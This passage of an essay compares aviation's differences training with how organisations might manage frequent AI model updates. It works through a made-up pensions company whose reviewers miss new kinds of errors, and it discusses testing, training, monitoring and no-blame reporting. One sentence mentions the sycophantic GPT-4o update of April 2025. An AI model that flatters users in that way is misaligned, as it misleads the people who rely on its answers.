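A staged release of an AI model can also create a mixed fleet. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 in ChatGPT to free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts on 7 August 2025, and said Enterprise and Edu customers would get it a week later. During that week, a consultant with a Plus account and a client with an Enterprise account could have asked ChatGPT the same question and received answers from different generations of model.

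Air traffic control is a closer comparison than the cockpit for working with several models at once, because two pilots on the same flight always have the same aircraft. Pina and Hansman (2007), in *Cognitive and Operational Implications of Non-Homogeneous*, studied what happens when airlines fit new equipment at different rates. Controllers then handle aircraft with different capabilities in the same airspace, which can increase their workload and limit the benefit of the new equipment. A manager who reviews drafts from several colleagues is in a similar position if the colleagues use different models and each model makes different mistakes.

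The mismatch is greatest halfway through the change. Suppose a large team shares out its reviews at random, and a fraction *p* of its members have the new model. The proportion of work reviewed by someone who uses the other model is:

mismatched reviews = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When 10 per cent of the team have the new model, 18 per cent of reviews are mismatched, and when half have it, 50 per cent are. A gradual release prevents a bad model from reaching everyone at once, but it prolongs the period when the team uses both models. Moving one whole team at a time would limit how many people are exposed to a bad model and keep colleagues who review each other's work on the same version.

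Users can sometimes tell which version they have from the name in the product's menu. They could not in April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic update under the existing name GPT-4o. People in an A/B test usually don't know which version they are getting either. An airline records which software each aircraft carries and trains pilots before assigning them to a version that requires training. An organisation that followed the same practice would tell staff about a model change before they received the new model, and label each draft with the model that produced it.

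### When software chooses the model

With GPT-5, OpenAI also introduced a router, which is software that selects which model answers each message. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the kind of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. The model could therefore change several times in one conversation without the user choosing to switch.

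The router also changed over time. OpenAI said it kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred. Even if neither model changed, the router could send the same question to a different model a month later.

On GPT-5's launch day, the router that chose between models failed for several hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Users had noticed poor answers but could not easily tell whether the new model or the router caused them. OpenAI soon added a menu with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings. Users who chose "Fast" or "Thinking" had a better idea of what they were using, but "Auto" still left the choice to the router.

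An airliner's autopilot also changes mode automatically, but a strip on the pilots' displays, called the flight mode annunciator, shows which mode is active. When pilots move from the 737 Classic to a Next Generation aircraft with newer displays, the FAA includes differences in the annunciator in their training. The equivalent for a chat tool would be to label every answer with the name of the model that produced it and to train users on what each model does badly.

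A fallback is a substitute model that takes over when the usual one is unavailable. When GPT-5 users reached their usage limit, smaller "mini" models answered instead. Heavy users may therefore be switched to a weaker model late in a long task, when they are tired and have come to trust the answers.

By aviation's standards, staff would need practice with the fallback as well as a warning that it is active. The FAA's rules for the head-up display are a useful example, because pilots train both with and without it. Staff could do part of a normal task with the mini model to learn which work to postpone when it takes over. Raulf's warning applies here too, since two tools with similar main models may have very different fallbacks.

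Organisations that build their own software have more control than people using ChatGPT. OpenAI's interface for developers returns the model's name with each response, so an organisation can record it and choose whether to show it to users.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that could send messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to another model, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. There may be good safety reasons for this switch, as there are for automatic protections on an aircraft. But users have to suspect a change before they ask about it, so they can miss one that an annunciator would show a pilot automatically.

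### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the menu that most ChatGPT users saw. Many objected, some because they had built working routines around the old model and others because they missed its warmer manner. Altman said the next day that Plus subscribers would be able to keep using it, and within a week OpenAI had restored it for all paying users. Free users remained on GPT-5.

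Paying users could now choose GPT-4o by name, which gave them more control than the router did. Those who used GPT-4o for writing and GPT-5 for analysis had in effect begun mixed-fleet flying. However, the name "GPT-4o" did not identify one fixed model, unlike the name of a pinned version.

By aviation's standards, these users would need different training depending on how they switched between models. Someone who went back to GPT-4o after three days and stayed there would need little help, since their old habits would still be fresh. Someone who kept using both would need a list of differences in each direction and regular practice catching each model's errors. Someone who returned after six months with GPT-5 would need a refresher before relying on GPT-4o for anything important.

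Altman had promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever withdrew GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. It was reasonable to stop supporting a model that so few people used, but the remaining users had probably relied on it most. They had 15 days to change, whereas airlines have three years to bring the MAX aircraft they already fly up to the new standard.

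## Applying the aviation steps to an AI tool that changes every few weeks

An organisation cannot control when its supplier releases a new model, but it can decide what its staff do between the release and the day they start relying on the model. The example of an imaginary pensions company, with made-up figures, illustrates how the aviation steps could fill that time and what they would cost.

### A more accurate model that lets more errors through

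The company uses an AI tool to draft replies to members' questions about their pensions, and 200 staff review the drafts before sending them. After a year with the same model, the reviewers know that it is weak on overseas transfers and divorce settlements. They spend ten minutes on each draft that covers either topic and about two minutes on any other.

When the developer releases a new model, the company tests the old and new models on 1,000 past questions, 300 from the weak categories and 700 from categories the reviewers trust.

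| Model and category | Errors in drafts | Share reviewers catch | Errors that reach members |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old model, weak categories | 80 | 90% | 8 |
| Old model, trusted categories | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| New model, weak categories | 30 | 90% | 3 |
| New model, trusted categories | 20 | 30% | 14 |

Accuracy rises from 92 to 95 per cent, yet the number of errors that reach members rises from 8 to 17. The reviewers are as careful as before, but they still skim the kinds of draft that a year's experience taught them to skim, and the new model has started making mistakes in those.

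Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Here it is 900 out of 920, or 98 per cent. They also defined a second test, local compatibility, which an update passes only if it is right in every case where a user rightly trusted the old model. Despite its high score, the update fails this test on all 20 of its new errors.

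If training raised the catch rate on the new errors to 80 per cent, four of them would reach members, along with three of the old kind, for a total of seven. If it raised the rate to only 50 per cent, 13 errors would get through. The company needs to catch at least 75 per cent of the new errors to match its record with the old model.

Suppose all 20 new errors concern part-time service or early retirement, which together account for 100 of the 1,000 drafts. Reading those 100 in full takes eight more minutes each, or about 13 hours, and catches ten more errors. If reviewers knew only that the new model made mistakes somewhere in the trusted categories, they would have to read all 700 drafts in full, which would take 93 hours to catch the same ten errors.

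Skimming divorce settlements, where the new model has improved, might recover the time, but it could undo most of the benefit of the training. The model still gets one draft in ten wrong in the weak categories. If reviewers relaxed and caught only 70 per cent of those errors, nine would reach members instead of three.

### Testing before anyone switches

The company first pins the old version, so nothing changes for reviewers during testing. It also decides, before seeing any results, how many errors may reach members, for instance no more than 8 per 1,000 drafts.

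The test is still needed when a new model is only slightly better than the old one. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, in many updates to language models, at rates of more than 60 per cent in some cases. It found more of them when the new model's overall gain was small.

The company should also break its results down by team, because an average can be a poor guide for one team. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) noted in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* that an update can improve a system overall while hurting its performance for particular users. They adjusted the training of models to suit individual users, which improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by around 20 per cent on average, but by up to 300 per cent for some. In the pensions company, the 50 reviewers who handle part-time service and early retirement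 face nearly all of the new risk.

The company then writes a short differences table for its own work.

| Item | Difference | Would a reviewer notice? | What reviewers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time service | Sometimes counts part-time years as full-time | No | Read in full and recalculate the service |
| Early retirement | Sometimes omits the reduction for early payment | No | Read in full and check the reduction |
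| Divorce settlements | Fewer errors, but still many | No | Keep reading in full |
| Style | Shorter replies | Yes | Nothing new |
| Questions in Welsh | Not tested | Unknown | Write the reply without the tool |

A notice would do for the change in style, but the first two rows call for practice.

### Why reviewers may not notice

The company measures the 30 per cent catch rate with a trial like the insurer's in the earlier example, giving 20 experienced reviewers drafts from the new model without a briefing. It should plant only a few known errors in the drafts, because reviewers who find a mistake in every second draft will start looking harder than they would at work.

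A company that releases a new model and relies on experienced staff to discover and report its faults may wait a long time. *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of how people's trust follows an AI system's performance, recorded 25 events in which the system got worse. In 16 of them, users' trust did not change. This was true of both experts and non-experts. Twenty-five events is a small number, however, and trusting a system is not the same as failing to catch its errors.

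The same study suggests that fixing the tool can work better than explaining its faults. When people trusted the system too much, corrections narrowed the gap between their trust and the system's own trust score on all six occasions, by raising that score. Additional explanations narrowed the gap on only one occasion out of four. The pensions company could add a simple program that recalculates part-time service and flags any draft with a different figure. Boeing made a similar correction when it changed MCAS to compare two sensors.

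### Training on the cases that changed

Some differences will have no automatic check, so reviewers still need training. The obvious way to train them is to show them examples from the old and new models side by side, but the choice of examples matters a lot.

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested this with 280 people and a simple computer game in which an AI agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves over five rounds, and after each round the researchers offered them a new version, which was sometimes worse. One group received only a text notice that the agent had changed. The others watched both versions play, either on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on a board chosen to make the difference in scores as large as possible.

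When the new version was worse overall, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw the familiar board chose correctly 42.0 per cent of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. The familiar board was better for judging whether an improved agent had improved on that board, but it helped little in judging the agent elsewhere.

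Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration (4.98 and 4.90 on a seven-point scale). A company that judged its training by asking staff whether they found it helpful could therefore keep the weaker method.

The players were not experts and the game was far simpler than a pension calculation, so the percentages would not apply to an office, but the method would be easy to copy. The company already has 20 drafts that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, and these are the obvious examples to use in training. It should also include some drafts that the new model improved, or reviewers may come to distrust everything the new model writes.

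Reviewers also need practice with immediate feedback. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people can learn through repeated experience to correct for an AI system's misleading signals of confidence. Participants adjusted their trust after each answer and learned more from some errors than from others. At work, a reviewer may not hear about a wrong pension figure until the member retires, so the training session has to provide the feedback. Two hours would be enough for a reviewer to check perhaps 20 drafts and see the correct answer after each one.

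The company then has to check whether the training worked. A quiz on the new model's weaknesses would be easy to give but could mislead. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people may report a different belief about an AI system after feedback and still rely on it as before. A reviewer might correctly answer that the model makes mistakes on part-time service, then skim the next such draft. The company should therefore use drafts with planted errors for the check as well, and give them to people who were not in the first trial.

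### Watching for errors after the change

Once reviewers start using the new model, a second person could re-read a random sample of the replies they approve. Errors are rare, so the sample would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 8 errors per 1,000 replies to 17, the company would need to re-read about 2,400 replies from each model.

Sampling each category separately is more efficient. If reviewers had received no training, 14 of every 100 replies about part-time service and early retirement would contain an error, and a sample of 20 of these replies would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one with an error. The company should take a few replies from every category, including those where its tests found nothing, because a fault the tests missed will appear in one of those categories.

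The company also needs to be able to return to the old model. Unlike an airline, which must use one aircraft for a whole flight, the company can divide the work between models. It could use the old model for part-time service and early retirement, on which that model made no mistakes in the test, and the new one for everything else. Three errors per 1,000 would then reach members, fewer than with either model alone, and reviewers could keep their existing habits.

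This works because the company knows which categories are affected. Sheng and Lu tested a version for cases where the affected categories are unknown, using statistical signals to send the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old model. On one set of programming problems, this caught 29.4 per cent of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems, it caught 40 per cent of the flips but brought no clear net gain, because the old model also gave wrong answers to some questions that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company might do worse.

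Dividing the work is also possible only until the developer withdraws the old model. By then the company must have trained its reviewers or found another solution. And it needs a plan for a day when no model is fit to use. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes how, in autumn 2026, bad data disrupted US radar and radio links and the FAA stopped flights nationwide. More than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over four hours because controllers had procedures for working with fewer flights and less data. The equivalent for the pensions company would be for staff to write a smaller number of urgent replies themselves, so some of them would need to stay in practice.

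### The cost of seven releases a year

The company would face seven new models a year if models came out at about the pace of OpenAI's recent releases. The cost of training all 200 reviewers on each one depends on how long the training takes.

| Training for each release | Staff hours per release | Staff hours per year | Hours per reviewer per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten-minute notice | 33 | 233 | 1.2 |
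| Two-hour practice session | 400 | 2,800 | 14 |

The longer sessions would take the time of nearly two full-time employees, but few releases should need them for everyone. If five releases needed only the notice and two needed practice, the total would be about 970 hours. If only the 50 reviewers who handle the affected categories took the practice session and the other 150 read the notice, training for one release would take 125 hours instead of 400.

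If the company sends 120,000 replies a year, or about 17,000 between releases, training would prevent about 170 errors from reaching members in the time between releases. Giving everyone the two-hour session and reading the affected drafts in full would take about 630 hours, or a little under four hours for each error prevented. That time is well spent if a wrong figure leads someone to retire on less money than they expected, but not if it only leads to a second letter.

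Marking the new model's 1,000 test drafts at five minutes each would take 83 hours per release, more than twice the total time spent on the ten-minute notice. The marking takes just as long when a firm has fewer reviewers, so a firm with ten would spend 83 hours on testing to decide how to train ten people. Small firms with similar work would do better to share a set of cases and divide the marking.

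### When releases come too fast

The most practical objection is that the next model will arrive before the company has finished adopting the last one. Suppose testing and the first trial take two weeks, and training and checks take another three. With a release every 52 days, reviewers would have only about 17 days of normal work before the cycle began again.

That is a good argument against adopting every release but a weaker one against the procedure. If the company can keep a version for six months, it could change models twice a year and spend no more than 800 hours a year on practice sessions, even if everyone attended both. Each change might be larger, so the company would have to test the new model against the one its reviewers know, however many releases it has skipped.

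Waiting also makes more work for reviewers, who in the example have to correct most of the 30 extra errors per 1,000 drafts that the old model produces. The company might reasonably adopt a new model sooner if the tests find no new errors in trusted categories, since reviewers would have little to unlearn.

The objection is much stronger for a company that cannot pin a version. If the developer can change the model overnight, the company can still run its tests every week and warn staff when something changes, but the warning will come after some of the errors. For work where those errors matter, it would be better to choose a supplier that offers fixed versions.

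### Nobody can list everything a model does

Several researchers doubt that aviation's methods suit AI at all. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) argues that traditional safety certification cannot handle recent technology that is opaque and unpredictable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found gaps in the FAA's rules for AI, including those on software assurance, testing, personnel training and pilot licensing. It also found a shortage of in-house expertise and a lack of agreed tests.

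European aviation has not settled how to certify AI either. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was still moving towards requirements for particular uses. The industry therefore does not yet offer a finished example of AI certification.

However, differences training requires less than certification. The pensions company only needs to know which of its reviewers' habits have become unsafe, not everything the new model might do, and it can estimate this from a sample. A sample will miss some differences, so the company also monitors the replies and keeps the option of returning to the previous model.

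*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's structural requirements can transfer to the documents that govern AI systems, but not to the systems themselves. A written document stays the same, so a reviewer can check whether it has all the parts it should. For the pensions company, the differences table would need an entry for every approved task, even if the entry is "not tested".

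A complete document can still be wrong. The early training documents for the 737 MAX would have been wrong even if every heading had an entry. According to the paper, nobody yet has the data to link a document's completeness score to failures in practice. Checking for completeness is worthwhile mainly because it takes little effort and reveals omissions.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is about military uses of AI, offers a harsher reply. It argues that developers have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined ones. On this view, safety-critical systems must meet established risk thresholds, including the large general-purpose models behind today's AI tools, and nobody should use a model for safety-critical work if it can't be shown to meet the threshold. This seems right for weapons and flight controls, but applying it to every office tool would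 rule out uses where a person can easily catch and correct the mistakes.

### Staff use the tool for other things

Pilots can use an aircraft only for flying, but a reviewer with a general AI tool may ask it to explain a tax rule or check a spreadsheet. The company's 1,000 pension questions are no evidence of how well the tool does either task.

The company can limit what it has to test by approving particular tasks and treating the rest as untested. It could then add tasks in order of risk, starting with the least risky. Gupta's *Research summary* (2020) describes a study of the aviation industry that favoured a similar approach, in which safety standards for AI apply to non-critical uses first. A month of using the tool to draft internal notes would show little about how well it calculates pensions, but it would help the company find out whether its testing and training procedures work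 on a task where mistakes do little harm.

Written limits also help after something goes wrong. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers' lack of transparency about testing makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish who is liable for harm. They draw on aviation software and other fields to propose better documentation and accountability for developers. A similar record inside the company would show whether the reviewer, the manager or the supplier had taken the tool beyond its approved use. People will still use the tool for unapproved tasks, particularly if it is good and the approved list is short.

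### No board tests each version

Nobody outside the pensions company will test the new model with its staff and publish a minimum amount of training, as a Flight Standardization Board does for aircraft. The company has to make that judgment itself, and it wants the new model to pass. A manager who has promised savings from the tool has an interest in finding that ten minutes of training is enough.

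The situation is not much better for the models themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by developers or outside firms that the developers choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence.

US legislators have proposed a more formal process in the FRONTIER Act. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, says the Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers licensed by the government. It would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The article warns that a shortage of inspectors could have the same effect as a ban, and gives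 the hypothetical example of a city where every inspection appointment has a nine-month wait. With that wait, a developer making seven releases a year would have about five newer models ready by the time of its appointment.

These verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework keeps catastrophic risks acceptably low. They would not test whether the pensions company's reviewers can spot a missing reduction for early retirement. So even if the bill became law, the company would still have nothing like the board's tests with pilots.

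The best available reply is to separate the roles within the organisation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models in use, warns against giving the same people several oversight roles. In the pensions company, the team that bought the tool could supply the new model and propose the training, while the complaints or audit team designs the trial and decides whether reviewers have passed. Several companies could go further and have their trade association run the trials. This would still be weaker than aviation's arrangement, because an airline cannot overrule the FAA.

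### Users hold no rating

Anyone with a password can use an AI tool, whereas a pilot must hold the right rating to fly an aircraft. MIT News' *Stratospheric safety standards* describes how MIT professors Marzyeh Ghassemi and Julie Shah came to see aviation as a model for regulating AI in health care. Their paper suggests that pilot training could be a model for teaching doctors to use AI tools, according to Engineers Ireland's *Highest of safety standards*. The same article says it takes about 15 years to become an airline captain, including a degree.

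That total doesn't suit a tool that may change seven times in one year. A doctor who spent even six months learning one model would qualify just as the developer was about to withdraw it. The shorter differences course is a more useful comparison because it assumes that pilots already know how to fly. Doctors and pension reviewers likewise know their own work and need to learn what has changed in the tool.

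An organisation can create a local version of the rating. The pensions company could record which model each reviewer has trained on and give reviewers access to a new model only after they complete the check with planted errors. A reviewer who had been on leave for two releases would take the practice session before returning to part-time service cases. No other employer would have to recognise this record, and a manager with a backlog could ignore it unless the software enforced the restriction.

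### Most AI work is less dangerous than flying

Aviation's safety standards vary with the kind of flying, so borrowing its methods need not mean holding a pension reply to the standard of an airline flight. A mistake on an airline flight can kill hundreds of people, while the company can usually send a correction if a pension reply is wrong. In *Personal aviation is about to get interesting*, Dourado contrasts the high safety bar for airlines with light and experimental aircraft, where allowing experiments has large benefits. New aviation technology often starts in these aircraft.

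An organisation can make the same distinction. It might let everyone try the new model for internal notes on the day of release, but it would follow all the steps for pension figures. The company's 17 errors per 1,000 replies would amount to about 2,000 a year, so a harm too small to notice in one reply may still matter in total.

The difference in risk also limits the comparison with aviation. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. Finding no errors in a test of 1,000 drafts would show only that the true error rate was probably below 3 in 1,000. The pensions company's procedure suits fairly common mistakes that people can correct. If one missed error could kill someone, the organisation would need a tool designed so that a single mistake could not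 be fatal.

### Learning from mistakes without blame

Most published arguments for using aviation as a model for AI governance concern how the industry learns from mistakes, more than how it approves aircraft. According to the University of North Dakota, anyone who works in US aviation can submit an anonymous safety report without punishment, and safety scientists study the combined data to find problems before they cause an accident. Ghassemi and Shah propose a similar limited immunity for people who report unsafe AI tools in health care.

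*Beyond Training* also considers aviation most informative about incident reporting. It cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU could improve the AI Act's reporting rules by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. But it cites Vermeer's finding that precedents such as the rules for nuclear technology and the internet offer only partial lessons for AI, and says the same of aviation.

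The pensions company could adopt no-blame reporting within a week. A reviewer who realises that she approved a wrong figure has found one of the 17 errors that the company most needs to know about. She may correct the member's record and say nothing if she expects a reprimand, whereas a no-blame report would let the company add the case to its tests and warn her colleagues. Each error report should name the model version, or the company may train people to look for a fault that the current version no longer has.

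Sharing such reports between companies would be more valuable but harder to arrange. Companies may describe the same fault differently, or use the same model with different instructions. They may also be reluctant to publish mistakes that competitors could use against them.

Regroup Playbook recommends an international body for AI modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which grew out of a conference in Chicago in 1944. Britain and the US could not agree there on who should control routes and fares, but the delegates agreed on technical standards for things like weather reports and pilot licences. ICAO still maintains those standards, and national regulators enforce them. An equivalent for AI could leave trade disputes aside and start with safety rules and a common way to classify incidents.

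The article concedes that no analogy fits AI perfectly, and the aviation analogy is weak on enforcement. A country can refuse to let a foreign airline land, which gives airlines a strong reason to meet common standards. It is harder to keep out a model that people can copy or reach over the internet. A common format for describing faults and changes would still help the pensions company, even if nobody could force every developer to adopt it.

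### Which practices carry over

The replies above leave some aviation practices almost intact, while others need changes or depend on institutions and guarantees that AI lacks.

| Aviation practice | Does it carry over? | What it means for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing people on the new version before training them | Yes | Measure how many planted errors experienced users catch without a briefing |
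| Checking what people can do | Yes | Use realistic work with known errors instead of a quiz alone |
| Comparing the new version with the one people know | Yes | Include any releases the organisation skipped |
| Recording which version was in use | Yes | Label each draft and each mistake with the model version |
| Reporting mistakes without blame | Yes | Protect users who report errors they missed, and add those cases to the tests |
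| Keeping the old version until people are ready | If altered | Pin it, plan around the withdrawal date, and divide work between versions where that is safer |
| Listing the differences | If altered | List sampled categories of work, and mark anything untested |
| Matching training to the difference | If altered | Also consider how serious an error would be and who handles the affected work |
| Requiring a rating | If altered | Control access within the organisation and renew it when a change requires training |
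| Separating the people who propose training from those who approve it | If altered | Give the decision to a team that did not buy the tool, or to a trade association |
| Tracing every software requirement to code and tests | No | Nobody writes a general model's behaviour line by line, so tests can only sample it |
| An independent board that tests each version with users | No | No such board exists for AI tools, and proposed checks on developers address other risks |
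| A permanent qualification recognised by law | No | Most users have none, and a model may disappear within a year |
| Confidence that fatal errors are extremely rare | No | Tests on a few thousand cases cannot provide it |
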